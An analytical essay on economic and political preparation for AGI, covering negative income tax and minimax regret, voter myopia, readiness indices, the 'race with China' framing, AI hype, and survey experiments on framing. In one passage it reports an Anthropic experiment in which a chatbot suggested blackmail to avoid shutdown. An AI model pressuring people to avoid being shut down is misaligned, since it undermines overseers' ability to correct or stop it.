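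*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay by Google DeepMind staff for the DeepMind Institute, compares eleven such policies. It evaluates how far each would give people agency and democratic power, protect their welfare and resilience, remain useful across different scenarios, and be feasible to implement. These criteria can conflict. For example, a monthly payment might protect people's welfare but leave them with less influence than they had as workers who could strike.

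*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind research paper, assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax measures. Its scenarios range from mild disruption to an economy that hardly needs human labour. It recommends a phased, "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

A negative income tax pays people whose income falls below a certain level. With a guarantee of $12,000 a year and a withdrawal rate of 40%,

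payment = 12,000 − 0.4 × income.

The payment reaches zero at an income of $30,000, so a designer who earns $45,000 gets nothing. If she loses that job and finds one that pays $15,000, she receives $6,000, and if she finds no work at all, she receives the full $12,000. Nobody has to decide whether she lost the job because of AI, a recession or a bad manager, so the scheme works without a forecast. But if a million people suffered the same fall in pay, the payments would cost $6 billion a year, and the government would lose most of the income tax those people had paid. Players in RAND's economic games faced the same problem.

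In decision theory, the regret of a choice is how much more it cost than the choice that turned out to be best. The invented figures below illustrate this, with losses in billions of dollars.

| Policy | Loss if disruption is mild | Loss if it is severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Retraining only | 10 | 80 | 40 |
| Negative income tax | 25 | 45 | 25 |
| Large payment to everybody | 60 | 40 | 60 |

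The negative income tax has the smallest worst-case regret, so a planner who wanted to avoid a bad mistake would choose it. The method ignores probabilities, which makes it attractive when experts disagree but also lets an unlikely scenario dominate the decision. In this example, a planner who put the chance of severe disruption below about 31% would expect to lose less by doing nothing. The method's result depends entirely on the estimated losses. In the DeepMind paper, several AI agents evaluated the policies automatically, so economists should check its estimates before a finance ministry relies on them.

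Anthropic has published nine categories of economic policy ideas and admits it does not know which will prove best. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company commits $200 million to a fund for large trials and evaluations of promising policies. Trials could supply the evidence these ideas lack. For the results to be credible, though, the researchers would need to be free to publish findings Anthropic disliked, such as evidence that a tax on AI companies worked well.

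### Why governments spend too little on preparing

The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra provided some of the best evidence on this question in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They combined county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They then compared how the president's party did in a county after the county received more money for disaster relief with how it did after the county received more money to prepare for disasters.

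Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. Government spending was consistent with those incentives, averaging about $3 billion a year on relief and about $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004. Yet Healy and Malhotra compared earlier preparedness spending with later damage and estimated that each dollar saved about $15 in future damage.

Healy and Malhotra's exact figure is uncertain, because the government did not distribute the money at random and counties that applied for it may have been more careful in other ways. The return on a small programme is also a poor guide to the return on further spending once a programme has grown to billions of dollars. The National Institute of Building Sciences, using a different method, later estimated that federal grants to reduce disaster damage saved about $6 per dollar. That is less than half of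 Healy and Malhotra's estimate, but it would still be an excellent return, so the political problem would remain.

The voters in this study may have been acting reasonably, given the preparedness paradox. A family that gets a cheque after a flood knows the government has helped, but a family whose street stayed dry can't easily tell whether the official who bought a new drain made a good decision or did a favour for a contractor.

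Even a visible success may not protect a programme. Project Impact, which the Clinton administration started in 1997, helped communities prepare for disasters. The Bush administration proposed to end it in a budget released on 28 February 2001, the same day that a strong earthquake hit Seattle, one of the first cities to take part. The programme ended even though local officials credited it with reducing the damage.

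Voters probably support preparing for AGI even less than preparing for floods, because they have seen floods but have never seen AGI. The $5 option in the earlier cost comparison may be the best choice and still win no votes. A minister can make support more likely by choosing measures that also have an everyday use. For example, a hospital's backup system helps patients during ordinary power cuts, so doctors will defend its budget even if they have no interest in AI.

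### How the best-prepared country fared

A minister who spends money on preparation needs a way to tell whether the country has become readier. The 2019 Global Health Security Index tried to measure how ready 195 countries were for epidemics. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Economist Intelligence Unit asked 140 questions about each country, covering its ability to prevent, detect and respond to disease, its health system, its compliance with international norms, and its political and environmental risks. The average score was 40.2 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9.

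In the first year of COVID-19, both countries had some of the highest death rates in the rich world. Haider and colleagues (2020), in *Epidemiology & Infection*, found no correlation between countries' scores and either the speed of their response or their mortality. Aitken and colleagues (2020), in the *Journal of Infection*, found that countries with higher scores tended to report more cases and deaths.

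These early comparisons were biased against the index in two ways. Rich countries have older populations, whom the virus was more likely to kill. They also test more people and record more of their deaths, while a country that missed most of its COVID-19 deaths could appear to have handled the pandemic well.

Later studies corrected for some of this and still disagreed. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, studied 177 countries and found no meaningful link between the index and infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Higher trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections. Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, used age-adjusted estimates of excess deaths and found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality, with the United States a clear exception. Some of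 Ledesma's team worked for organisations behind the index, but their adjustments were reasonable.

The studies suggest that the index may have helped distinguish countries with very weak health systems from well-equipped ones, but could not identify which country would perform best. The total score also concealed weaknesses. The United States ranked first overall but 175th for access to healthcare, so strong laboratories could offset poor access in the total, even when patients avoided the doctor because of the cost.

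The index's credit for holding exercises can also be misleading, because a country could gain points for an exercise that, like Crimson Contagion, showed its plans did not work.

### How to build a readiness score

Researchers are now building similar scores for AI. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* sets out a good order for doing this. Researchers first define the outcome they care about, then name the capacities that should influence it, and only then choose measurable indicators. To choose well, they have to explain how a shock would lead to harm. Otherwise, they will tend to count whatever data they can find.

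Most existing indices do not measure a country's capacity to respond to artificial general intelligence. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) reviews several, including one from the International Monetary Fund that scores 174 economies on their digital infrastructure, skills and regulation. These help a country adopt AI, but adoption can increase its exposure. A country that moves all its benefit payments online may rise in such a ranking while giving attackers a more valuable target.

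Rost's own index measures how ready 31 jurisdictions are for the possibility that an AI system might be sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure or suffering. He takes no position on whether that is likely. Of the index's six categories, professional readiness and policy each count for 20%, and institutional engagement, research, public discourse and adaptive capacity each count for 15%. A large language model helped score each jurisdiction, and experts reviewed the results in several rounds. Britain came first with 49 out of 100, partly because a 2022 law on animal sentience gave it a standing committee that could serve as a model. Every jurisdiction did best on research and worst on professional readiness.

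An advantage of the index is that readers can see its categories and weights and disagree with them. Rost calls it preliminary and wants more experts to check the scores. Its use of a language model is an obvious weakness, since the model may have more information about countries that publish a lot in English, and the scores may reflect the volume of discussion rather than readiness.

With Rost's weights, an ordinary average can also hide a serious weakness in one category. Suppose one country scores 40 in every category. A second scores 40 for policy and institutions, 90 for research, 50 for public discourse, 45 for adaptive capacity and only 5 for professional readiness. The average puts the second country ahead with almost 43 points, although its doctors, lawyers and journalists would hardly know what to do. A weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them,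 drops further when one score is very low. It gives the second country about 31 points and leaves the first at 40.

We can't tell from either formula whether the score predicts anything. Within two years, researchers could test the health index against a pandemic, but they have no comparable event for AI sentience. Until they do, Rost's index is best read as a list of missing institutions, and small differences in rank mean very little.

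### Testing the response itself

An index of readiness for AGI would have a similar problem with the most extreme scenarios, but it could measure how governments handle smaller shocks that already occur. That would require watching people respond as well as counting laws and committees. The table gives examples for an attack on a government computer system.

| What to test | What a paper survey records | What a drill could measure |
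|---|---|---|
| Response time | Whether a monitoring centre exists | Hours from the first sign of the attack to isolating the system, and then to restoring it |
| Authority | Whether the law grants emergency powers | Whether the official on duty knows who can order a shutdown, and can reach that person at 3 a.m. |
| Rehearsed plans | Whether a plan exists and staff have held an exercise | Whether staff can follow the plan without email, and how many faults from the last drill they have fixed |

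An attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late November 2026 shows why the results should stay separate. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that the attackers used AI tools and that the government was "prepared for this scenario", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Officials took services offline as a precaution, and payments continued. But claimants still could not log in on the fourth day to make new claims or update their details, according to El Balad's *تحذيرات بريطانية من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي مع اقترابه من تجاوز السيطرة البشرية*, an Arabic summary of *Guardian* reporting. The department would therefore pass a test of whether it could keep paying people but do badly on one of how fast it could restore its services.

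In the same article, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, complained that no body was responsible for making sure ministries met a minimum standard of digital resilience, and that the government knew too little about its own computer systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announces a new Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. The committee could settle disputes between ministers, but it cannot isolate a network at night, so a named official needs the power to do that.

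The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience". A household could test this advice by trying to pay for a week's shopping from the second account. The second account would not help if both banks relied on the same payment network and that network went down, just as three layers of defence fail together when they share a fault.

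Britain is also about to set one response time in law. Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, providers of essential services would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Inspectors could easily check whether providers met this deadline. But a company might report an attack after 20 hours and take three weeks to recover, so the government would need to record recovery times as well.

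People will prepare for a specific drill if they know its date and subject, so inspectors should choose some departments at random and give them little notice, with safeguards to keep tests from interrupting real payments. Inspectors could also publish how quickly they expect each department to recover from an attack. After the next real incident, anyone could compare those estimates with actual recovery times and check whether the departments with the best scores recovered first.

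## How talk about a technology shapes policy

A government prepares for an emergency only if some official sees doing so as part of her job. How people talk about a technology influences which emergencies officials think about, who takes charge of them, and which measures seem sensible.

### From words to policy

Suppose that an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers. Officials could frame the incident in at least three ways.

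| Description | Who takes charge | Remedy that seems natural | Experts whom officials consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crime | Interior ministry and police | More investigators, longer sentences | Detectives |
| A faulty product | Consumer or business ministry | Safety tests, compensation for victims | Engineers and insurers |
| A foreign attack | Defence ministry | Secrecy, export controls, retaliation | Intelligence officers |

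Ministers have time for only a few problems, so a break-in to a hospital's computers may never reach a minister if the hospital's managers call it a computer fault. Once a ministry takes charge, it hires people and asks for money to deal with the kind of problem it thinks it has, which makes the description hard to change. A committee that hears only from intelligence officers will learn a lot about foreign attackers and very little about badly written software.

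In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones showed that media coverage of nuclear power and political control over it changed together. In the 1950s, American magazines mostly presented nuclear power as cheap, modern energy, and one commission and one joint committee of Congress controlled the subject. As coverage turned to accidents and radiation, other committees began to hold hearings. Congress split up the commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977. But nuclear plants were also becoming much more expensive, so the change in coverage was not the only possible cause of the change in control.

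### Promises that commit people

Sociologists of expectations study how statements about the future affect what people do now. Van Lente's central claim in *Promising technology* (1993) is that promises turn into requirements. For example, an engineer promises a better battery to get a grant, the funder writes the promise into the contract, and the engineer must now deliver it. Competitors hear about the grant and start their own programmes in case the promise is true. Nerlich (2017) explains that people who portray a future persuade others to invest in it, which helps to bring that future about. Expectations matter most before there is a product to test. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, give the example of gene therapy, where investors had to keep paying for years before anyone could show that it worked.

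One of van Lente's cases is the race for high-definition television. Japan's public broadcaster had developed a system by the 1980s, and in 1986 Japan proposed it as the world standard. European governments and manufacturers feared losing their television industry, so they blocked the proposal and started a rival programme the same year. They abandoned their system in 1993, after American engineers showed that digital transmission worked better. High-definition television did become common, as promised, and most households now have it. But the belief that Europe had to beat Japan led Europe to spend years on an analogue system that hardly anyone used.

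### What a country imagines a technology is for

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for something broader than a promise, which usually comes from a particular person or company. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, by Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling, defines an imaginary as "imagined forms of social life and social order" that centre on scientific and technological projects. In practice, it is a widely held idea of what sort of country a technology will help to build.

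*Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) compares nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American government presented itself as a responsible regulator that kept a potentially runaway technology under control, while the South Korean government presented nuclear power as a means of national development. Jasanoff and Kim argue that these ideas help explain why the two countries responded so differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the anti-nuclear movement. An accident suggested to American officials that they had failed to contain the technology, whereas South Korean officials could treat it as a technical problem on the way to a richer country.

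Comparing countries shows that the same news can lead to different policies, but it is harder to tell how much of the difference came from the ideas. South Korea had little fuel of its own and an authoritarian government until the late 1980s, so it might have continued building reactors whatever its leaders said about them.

### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film in which Soviet missiles destroy Kansas City and people in nearby Lawrence die of radiation sickness. About 100 million people watched it. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons hoped it would turn voters against President Reagan's military build-up, and some of his supporters feared it would.

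William Adams and colleagues compared national surveys from just before and just after the broadcast of *The Day After* and found hardly any change in opinions about nuclear policy (*Before and After The Day After*, 1986). Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed the same people twice and found some effects, including on how much people worried about nuclear war, but no general turn against Reagan (*The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television*, 1985).

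Most Americans already thought that a nuclear war would be terrible before ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about one, in 1983. They could agree about that and still disagree about how to prevent one. Immediately after the film, Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC and argued that it showed why the government's policy was right.

People also credit the film with changing Reagan's mind. After watching it at Camp David in October 1983, he wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed" and that the United States had to do everything it could to maintain a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war. New American missiles arrived in West Germany on schedule the following month. Reagan did become more conciliatory in 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated such missiles. The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, has denied a popular story that Reagan then sent him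 a telegram saying the film had played a part.

The diary is good evidence that the film affected Reagan's mood, but weak evidence that it affected the treaty, because so much else happened in those four years. Reagan received a detailed briefing on American plans for nuclear war that autumn, learned that a NATO exercise had alarmed Soviet leaders, and began negotiating with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985.

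### Genetically modified food in Europe

European governments changed their policy on genetically modified food, and an early decision about how to classify it made that easier. In 1986 the American government decided to regulate such products under existing laws, mostly according to what they contained. In a 1990 directive, the European Community instead made genetic modification itself the reason for control. The Commission's environment department led the work on the directive, so environment ministers already had the power to delay modified food before most Europeans had heard of it.

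In 1996 British supermarkets began selling a purée made from genetically modified tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and it sold well. That March, after years of reassuring the public about "mad cow disease", the British government admitted that the disease had probably caused a fatal illness in people. Later that year, modified soya arrived from the United States mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not choose between them. Campaigners and newspapers attacked "Frankenstein food", and by 1999 the main supermarkets were removing modified ingredients from their own products. In June 1999 several governments announced that they would block new approvals. The European Union approved no new modified products from late 1998 until May 2004.

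The name alone cannot explain this, because an American professor coined "Frankenfood" in a letter to *The New York Times* in 1992 and Americans went on eating modified food. George Gaskell and colleagues compared surveys and press coverage in Europe and the United States in *Worlds Apart?* (1999), and found that Europeans were more likely to have threatening images of modified food and trusted their regulators less. Many Europeans who opposed modified food still supported medical uses of the same science, so they were not simply afraid of genetics.

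The frightening name probably did more harm to the industry in Europe than in the United States because European officials had just been wrong about beef and the soya shipments had taken away people's choice about eating modified food. European law also required special approval for modified food, so opponents could demand that ministers stop the approvals. Americans could complain about modified food, but their government had no such process to stop.

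### The race with China

AI companies and American politicians often describe the development of AGI as a race with China. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) gave an early warning about this rhetoric in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They distinguished the risks of the rhetoric from those of an actual race, and thought that both could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. Rhetoric can do this before there is a race, because each side hears the other's speeches and starts to hurry. They accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. Their short paper discusses only possible consequences, so it cannot show how often they occur.

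In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the much stronger claim that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one (the passage appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. In his view, the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States, and many of the people who talk about China stand to gain from investment or weaker regulation.

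His evidence about China comes mainly from official plans and observable spending. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, report no sign of a huge state project to build AGI and say that most of the government's influential advisers doubt it is imminent. China's leaders want companies to use AI throughout the economy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, adds that the government's main AI strategy does not mention AGI. The five-year plan from March 2026 mentions it only as something to explore. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told Congress much the same.

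Transformer also documents how Americans have used the story:

- In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official decided that this was a sales pitch.
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would help Chinese competitors. Facebook was then in trouble over its handling of users' data.
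- In 2024 a website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for told Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would let China take the lead.
- In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on President Trump's AI plan, including in its case for looser copyright rules.

Politicians of both parties use the same language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Republican and a Democratic senator who both spoke about beating China at a hearing that May. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

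The main reply is that the rivalry is real. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, by Graylin, criticises the story of a race but accepts that the competition and its risks are genuine, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke expect competition to continue. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. The Lowy Institute describes Chinese laboratories as close behind the American ones and well placed to follow them to superintelligence. Published plans also cannot settle what a government intends, because, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out, outsiders have to infer the intentions of a government that debates its policies in private.

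This reply shows that "fiction" is the wrong word, but it doesn't refute much of Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. Two countries can compete over chips, exports and weapons without either believing that the first to build AGI will permanently dominate the other. That belief makes a few months of safety testing look like too long a delay. On the available evidence, it is far more common in Washington than in Beijing, though Chinese leaders could adopt it quickly. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) treats the race as a serious danger in its own right, and Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes how American technology controls and China's responses already make each other worse.

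Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the United States should not race even if it fears China, because racing carries three risks. China might win. Either country might start a war because it thinks the other is about to gain a decisive advantage, and AI is much harder to count than missiles. Both countries might lose control of what they build. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence, but they worry that American policy could change that.

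American policy suggests that people who describe AI development as a race can still disagree completely about what to do. The Biden administration thought the United States was in a race, so it restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Officials in the Trump administration also talked about winning, but some of them wanted China to depend on American chips. The race framing is more useful for ruling out options, since a politician who has promised to win a race will find it hard to argue for slowing down.

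### Hype, and warnings as advertising

Some critics think the problem starts with the idea of AGI itself. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that people present AGI as the next big step for language models with little proof of how large that step is. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, offers a theory of why such claims last. Ordinary hype about a product fades when the product disappoints, but "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some unspecified time, so nobody can check the promise now and investors keep funding the work.

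He bases this on a reading of statements by people who lead or promote work on AGI, and sorts the uncertainties in them into nine kinds. Four concern what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. For example, he cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI for business purposes as a system that earns $100 billion in profits. Such a vague goal suits investors because almost any advance can count as progress towards it.

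Belsunces Gonçalves also argues that warnings help sell the product. A company that says its technology could end the human race implies that the technology is extraordinarily powerful and that the company's own leaders are the responsible people to look after it. His example is Altman, who warned the Senate about AI in May 2023 and was also involved in Worldcoin, a business that offered a way to identify people in an economy full of AI.

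The explanation is plausible for some statements, but some of the evidence is weak. Belsunces Gonçalves says that predicted dates for AGI keep shifting, but a 2011 prediction he cites gives an even chance of AGI by 2028, and one from 2025 says AGI will begin in 2030, only two years later. He also says that an open letter calling for a pause in AI training came six days after Altman's testimony, when it came nearly two months before. More seriously, he reports a scientific controversy about whether AGI is feasible, then later writes as if it had been settled in the sceptics' favour.

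People can also check some of the promises before AGI arrives, as the AI Futures Project did when it graded its predictions for 2025. These checks let people tell which forecasters keep being wrong.

The charge that warnings are advertising is similarly weak when people use it to dismiss every warning. Smoke alarm manufacturers profit from fear of fire, but the danger of fire is real. Many people who warn about AGI have nothing to sell, and some want to close the companies' main projects. It is better to judge a company's warning by what the company gives up because of it. Anthropic's six-week delay in late 2026 is better evidence of sincerity than an essay.

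Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that officials who write rules for hypothetical future systems neglect people whom AI already harms, such as workers under constant surveillance. This could well happen, because officials have limited time. But labour protection was weak long before people talked about superintelligence. Showing that such talk displaced labour protection would require a case in which officials dropped a labour measure to work on AGI.

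### Alarm, reassurance and promise

People choose a tone to suit what they want from an audience. Companies tend to promise benefits when they need money or permission to build. Altman has written that AGI will make many goods much cheaper, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has said that it could cure terrible diseases. The investor Marc Andreessen also invoked AI's benefits when he warned that slowing it down would kill the people it could have saved.

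Officials and companies offer reassurance when they want to avoid new rules or calm the public. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, calling the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Campaigners use alarm to ask for regulation, while military contractors use alarm about China to ask for bigger budgets. One person can use all three tones. Altman has warned senators about the dangers of AI, promised abundance, and told an interviewer that after AGI the world would mostly go on as before. An official's idea of what to prepare for could depend on which of these statements they heard.

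Groups that campaign about AI risk have recently changed their audience. For about a decade, rich donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading universities, think tanks and governments to take the risk of human extinction seriously. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that in 2026 part of the same movement turned to people who make online videos. One eight-week fellowship in California required experienced creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI, has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

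The British group ControlAI explains the change by reporting that all the videos on its YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total, while a single paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million. But views do not show that anyone changed their mind. Hank Green, whose science channel carried a ControlAI video with 1.8 million views, said that he himself leaned towards thinking it silly to believe AI would kill us.

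Creators also have reasons to exaggerate. Drew Spartz made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Hardly anyone watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the company's paper. The video then reached 10 million views. The new title had some basis in the research, but viewers may remember only the murder. If creators keep choosing titles this way, the public will hear most about the results that sound worst, which may not be the ones officials most need to prepare for.

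Opponents are spending much more. Transformer reports that a political fund backed by OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour AI. The former White House adviser David Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. Merve Hickok, who runs a group that promotes fairness in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides had polarised the subject, so policymakers now either embrace AI safety or reject it. Campaigners who seek a mass audience risk adding to this polarisation, because a party can decide to oppose a cause once it is widely known.

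### "Superintelligence" in 2026

American officials began using the campaigners' vocabulary in September 2026, though many did not share the campaigners' aims. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump then used the term for a voluntary accord with six companies. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New "Super Intelligence" Czar*.

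The United States said both governments had agreed on the name of the dialogue. But China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. Reuters reported, however, that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the other term. The difference fits what Ó hÉigeartaigh and others say about Chinese priorities. The name could also affect what is discussed, since a dialogue on AI leaves room for chips and trade, while one on superintelligence would seem to call for specialists in controlling very capable systems. But diplomats can put any subject on the agenda, whatever the dialogue is called.

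The episode suggests that talking about AI as a race does not rule out cooperation. Rendall and colleagues note that in mid-September Trump was still insisting that whoever wins AI wins, and that less than two weeks later his government announced talks with its supposed opponent. The talks might still have gone further without the rhetoric.

### How to show that a frame caused a policy

Officials often adopt whatever language justifies a decision they have already made, so a speech about an AI race shortly before a vote is weak evidence that the speech changed the vote. To show that it did, a researcher has to estimate how officials would have voted without it.

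One way is to compare changes in two groups. Suppose that industry witnesses talk about China to ten state committees and do not appear before ten others. In the first group, support for a safety bill falls from 60% to 40%. In the second, it falls from 55% to 50%. The estimated effect of the testimony is

(40 − 60) − (50 − 55) = −15 percentage points.

The figures are invented, and the estimate's reliability depends on the comparison. If lobbyists visited the committees where they already expected to win, support might have fallen further there even without the testimony. The estimate would be more convincing if chance had decided which committees heard the testimony, for example because a storm grounded the witnesses' flights.

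Randomised experiments can provide that element of chance, but nearly all framing experiments measure what members of the public say in surveys. A few researchers have tested real votes. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson sent poll results about a spending proposal to a randomly chosen half of the members of New Mexico's lower house. Those members then voted more in line with what their constituents wanted. Butler and Nickerson tested information rather than a frame, but researchers could use the same design to send legislators one of two accurate briefings on AI, one describing it as a race and the other as an untested product.

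Historians can also use private records, especially drafts and diaries from before a decision, when officials had less need to justify it. None of the studies of AGI rhetoric described above compares officials who heard a frame with similar officials who did not. California's SB 1047 shows why such evidence matters. Opponents warned that the bill would help China, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. But in his veto message he objected mainly that it singled out the largest models without considering how risky their uses were. He may have worried about China without saying so, and a researcher would need the advice his staff gave him that month to find out.

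## Testing how framing changes public opinion

Researchers can easily test framing on the public by choosing what a few thousand people read before they answer a survey. They can rarely do the same with officials, such as a governor deciding whether to veto a bill. Since early 2024, they have run several large survey experiments on framing AI. For anyone who has to describe AGI to voters, the results suggest how much the description affects opinion.

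### How a survey experiment works

A polling company recruits people online and randomly assigns each of them to a group. One group might read an article about AI taking jobs, another might read one about AI curing diseases, and a control group reads nothing. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar in age, politics and everything else, so any difference in their answers that is too large to be luck must come from the articles. If 52% of the control group and 57% of those who read about lost jobs support a tax on robots, the article raised support by about five points.

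What a change of five points means depends on which outcome the question measures.

| Outcome | Typical question |
|---|---|
| Belief | How likely is AI to replace most office workers within ten years? |
| Worry | How worried are you about losing your job to AI? |
| Policy support | Should the government pay to retrain people who lose their jobs? |
| Salience | Which of these ten problems is the most important? |

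A frame can change people's beliefs about AI, their level of worry, their support for a policy, or the importance they give it when voting, without changing the other three. An accountant of 64 may come to believe that AI will replace accountants but not worry about it, because he retires next year. His daughter may worry a great deal and still think retraining is a waste of money. Her neighbour may tell pollsters that she supports retraining but never consider it when she votes.

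### Support and salience

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They found that support for regulating AI was already strong in all seven countries and did not depend on whether people were on the left or the right.

The researchers then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random. One proposal might put safety first and rely on an international body, while the other puts innovation first and lets companies regulate themselves. The choices let researchers estimate how much each feature adds to a proposal's appeal. The gap between safety and innovation was 12 percentage points, about four times as large as the gap between government and company control or between international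 and national rules. Americans had no clear preference between international and national rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones, which is discouraging for a treaty between the two countries.

People who support regulation may not care much about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Although 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

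A politician can safely ignore a popular measure if the voters who favour it won't notice. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when an issue has low salience, policy depends mainly on elites and institutions, and they expect this to favour the technology companies. An experiment that measures only support for regulation can therefore miss salience, which matters most politically. If most people already favour regulation, a frame has little room to increase support, but it could still move AI up people's list of concerns, for example from ninth place to third. None of the large framing experiments described below used salience as its main outcome.

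### Telling people that AI will take their jobs soon

If voters neglect AI because it seems remote, telling them that it will arrive soon might make them take it more seriously. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). A control group read no forecast.

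According to the abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025), the earlier dates generally did not make respondents more worried about losing jobs or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or spending on retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no difference in policy preferences.

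UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), first says that earlier dates made people slightly more anxious, but later says that only the 2060 date significantly increased worry, perhaps because it was more believable. The first statement conflicts with the abstract. The second may be true, but when researchers compare three groups on several questions, one result can easily stand out by chance.

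According to the release, participants hardly changed their own estimates of when jobs would disappear. Menon and Zhang therefore tested the effect of reading an early date, but not the effect of believing it. People who expected to lose their jobs within two years might want very different policies. The experiment also took place when 2026 was two years away and AI systems were much weaker, so the same text might have a different effect now.

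### What a null result rules out

When an experiment finds no effect, readers need to know how small an effect it could have found. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. With two groups of *n* people each, the smallest effect that meets this standard is about

2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations.

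A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread around the average. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which raises the chance of detection to 80%. Menon and Zhang had four groups of about 610 people, so the smallest effect they could reliably detect was

2.8 × √(2/610) = 0.16 standard deviations.

On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so this is an effect of 8 points. If an early date had raised support for retraining from 50% to 58%, the experiment would probably have detected it, but it would have missed a rise to 53% about four times out of five. The null result is therefore good evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a three-point gain, which would be a very good result for a campaign to get from a single paragraph.

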